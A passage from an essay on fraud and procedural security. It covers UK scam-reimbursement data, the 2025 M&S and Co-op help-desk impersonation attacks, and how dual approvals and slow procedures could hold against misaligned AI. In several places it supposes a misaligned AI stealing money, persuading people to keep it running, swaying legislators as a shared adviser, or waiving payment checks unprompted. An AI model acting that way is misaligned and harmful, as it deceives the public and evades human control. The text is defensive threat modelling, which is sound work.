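To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so it can't yet tell whether long investment scams have become rarer.

It is difficult to say how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to the whole market at once and there was no comparison group. Losses were also falling beforehand. Payment Expert, citing the regulator's data, reports that they were 18% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Some firms may have been preparing for the rule, which the regulator had finalised in December 2023, but other causes are possible.

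An earlier voluntary reimbursement code allows a partial comparison, because the new rule changed less for the many large banks that had signed it than for the firms that hadn't. The firms outside the code were more likely to report major new investment in preventing fraud. One said that its chief executive led a review because of the rule, and that its losses were later about half what it had forecast. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most.

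That pattern fits the idea that firms acted because they would have to pay. But firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to have better ones the next anyway, and those with the weakest checks had the easiest improvements left to make. I think the rule probably caused a substantial part of the fall, mainly because the firms say they made decisions because of it. We can't tell from the data which measures worked, since many firms introduced better monitoring, warnings and payment holds at about the same time.

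Greater public caution is an unlikely explanation, because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. There is also little sign that expecting a refund made people careless. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, although some said this ground was hard to use.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments abroad rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, a little over half the size of the fall at home, though the two figures cover different dates, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. The consumer group Which? also points to a sharp increase in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank. The growth in cryptocurrency scams began before the rule, and the 21% estimate already includes most of it. Frontier Economics still finds a net benefit after accounting for the extra £44 million to £56 million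 a year it estimates firms spend on prevention and administration.

Refunds also limit the harm, because they reduce what a deceived person loses. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the rule's first 18 months, 88% of the losses on claims that qualified. But refunds don't take the money away from the criminal, so a misaligned AI that needs money would gain as much from a theft whether or not the victim was refunded. In the evaluation's data, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of qualifying claims.

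### How procedures fail

In April 2025, attackers got into the systems of two large British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, by impersonating people who worked there or had access. Executives from both companies described the attacks to members of parliament in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). At the Co-op, an attacker impersonated an employee and correctly answered several security questions to get the employee's account reset. The attackers began to misuse the account about an hour later.

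The attacker passed the Co-op's verification procedure by answering questions about the employee. These tested only whether he knew certain facts, which an attacker can buy, look up or trick out of someone. A reset is particularly dangerous because it bypasses every other check on the account. Even if a company gives all its staff security keys, when new keys can be registered by phone, the security of each account depends on how well the company verifies callers.

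Archie Norman, the chairman of M&S, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that M&S's attackers used "sophisticated impersonation" and that their way in partly involved another company. He said 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems and an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. M&S expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

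The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave advice within weeks, before it had confirmed how the attackers got in. In *Incidents impacting retailers*, Ellison and Whitehouse told companies to review how help desks identify staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with extra powers. A company could require the employee's manager to confirm a reset through the manager's own signed-in account, or have the employee collect a new key in person. Either check would inconvenience someone locked out on a Sunday evening, which is presumably why many companies rely on identity questions instead.

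At the Co-op, other defences limited the damage. Its software detected the misuse within minutes and restricted the account. Its payment systems were separate from the part of the network under attack, and the company stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. But the attackers copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth, and the Co-op took about two weeks to restore the services it had shut down to protect itself.

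Procedures also weaken when people make exceptions for the powerful. A chief executive who finds call-backs tedious may tell the finance team to act on his emails without them. Attackers then gain more by impersonating him than anyone else in the company, and junior staff learn not to challenge important people. Any exemptions should go to the people whose requests can do the least harm.

Fatigue has a similar effect without anyone deciding on it. An employee who approves 200 payments a day, nearly all of them legitimate, may stop reading them. Attackers exploit this by repeatedly sending sign-in requests to someone's phone until she taps "approve" to make them stop. A company can reduce the problem by asking for fewer approvals, so that people have time to think about the ones that matter.

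None of the identity checks stop a genuine employee whom someone has recruited, because she has the right voice, phone and key. Requiring a second person's approval can stop her, because the attacker then needs two willing people. If one employee in 1,000 would agree to help, the chance that two particular employees both would is one in a million if their decisions are independent. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the chance is about three in 10,000, or 300 times higher. Colleagues who share a grievance, or a devotion to the same chatbot, could plausibly be that closely linked. Choosing the approver at random from another department would help, as would hiding the approver's identity from the requester.

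### Votes, opinions and policy

These procedures work because someone can define the action in advance and say who may take it. A bank, for example, can list who may approve a payment above £50,000. Nobody can draw up a similar list of who may change their mind about immigration, and there is no point at which a second person could block the change.

Election officials check that each voter is eligible and votes once. They don't ask whether she made up her mind after talking to a chatbot for six months, and most people would strongly object if they did. Similarly, a personhood credential could show that 100,000 real people signed a petition to keep an AI model running, but not whether the model had persuaded them to sign or whether that should make their signatures count for less.

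Parliamentary committees, repeated votes and second chambers resemble second approvals and delays. They can stop a small group from passing a law overnight, but they give much less protection if most members believe the same false thing, perhaps because they all use the same AI adviser. The correlation between their mistakes could then be close to 1, and another chamber whose members use that adviser would add very little protection.

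Government decisions sometimes end in a defined action, such as connecting an AI system to a weapons network or publishing a model's weights. A legislature could require approval from several independent bodies and a waiting period before such an action takes effect. An AI could still persuade people that the action was wise, but it would have to keep them persuaded for longer, and opponents would have time to reply.

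### What aligned AI could put in place early

Aligned systems could do much to spread these procedures before anyone needs them. Like the server patch, a rule built into a company's payment software still applies after trained employees leave.

FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) counts 5 billion passkeys in use and finds that 68% of organisations already use, are testing or are introducing them for employee sign-ins. But passwords are still common alongside them, and an attacker who can choose the password option on the sign-in page can bypass the passkey. Aligned AI could rewrite old software that accepts only passwords and help people register a spare device, so that companies could switch passwords off and fewer employees would need a reset.

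An aligned AI could search an organisation's rules for actions that one person can take alone. A hospital might learn that any of 300 employees can export every patient's records, and that a single help-desk worker can give a caller the same access. The AI could find such gaps much faster than a human auditor, and the hospital could close many of them within days. The list of gaps would be equally useful to an attacker, so the hospital would have to guard it closely until they were closed.

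AI could also reduce the time required. It could call the director back within seconds of each request, including at night, and read him the details before asking him to confirm. But if directors get used to AI calls asking them to approve payments, an attacker can imitate those calls. The director should therefore answer in the company's own app, after signing in with his key.

The final check is better left to simple software than to an AI. A program that refuses any payment without two valid signatures can't be persuaded to make an exception, and an auditor can read all of its code. If an AI may waive the second signature when it judges a payment safe, an attacker will try to persuade it to do so, and a misaligned AI could waive it unprompted. An AI can still suggest stricter rules or raise an alarm without having the power to make exceptions.

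Other measures depend on decisions that AI can't make for people. Camera makers and publishers have to adopt C2PA before a missing signature means much, and a family has to choose its own password. Personhood credentials would probably take longest, because an issuer has to check millions of people, and agreeing on the issuer is as difficult as agreeing on who should choose an AI adviser. The checks also become harder as AI gets better at forging documents and faces. An issuer that starts now can still see most applicants in person and compare them with older records, so it will have an easier job than one that starts after a wave of false identities.
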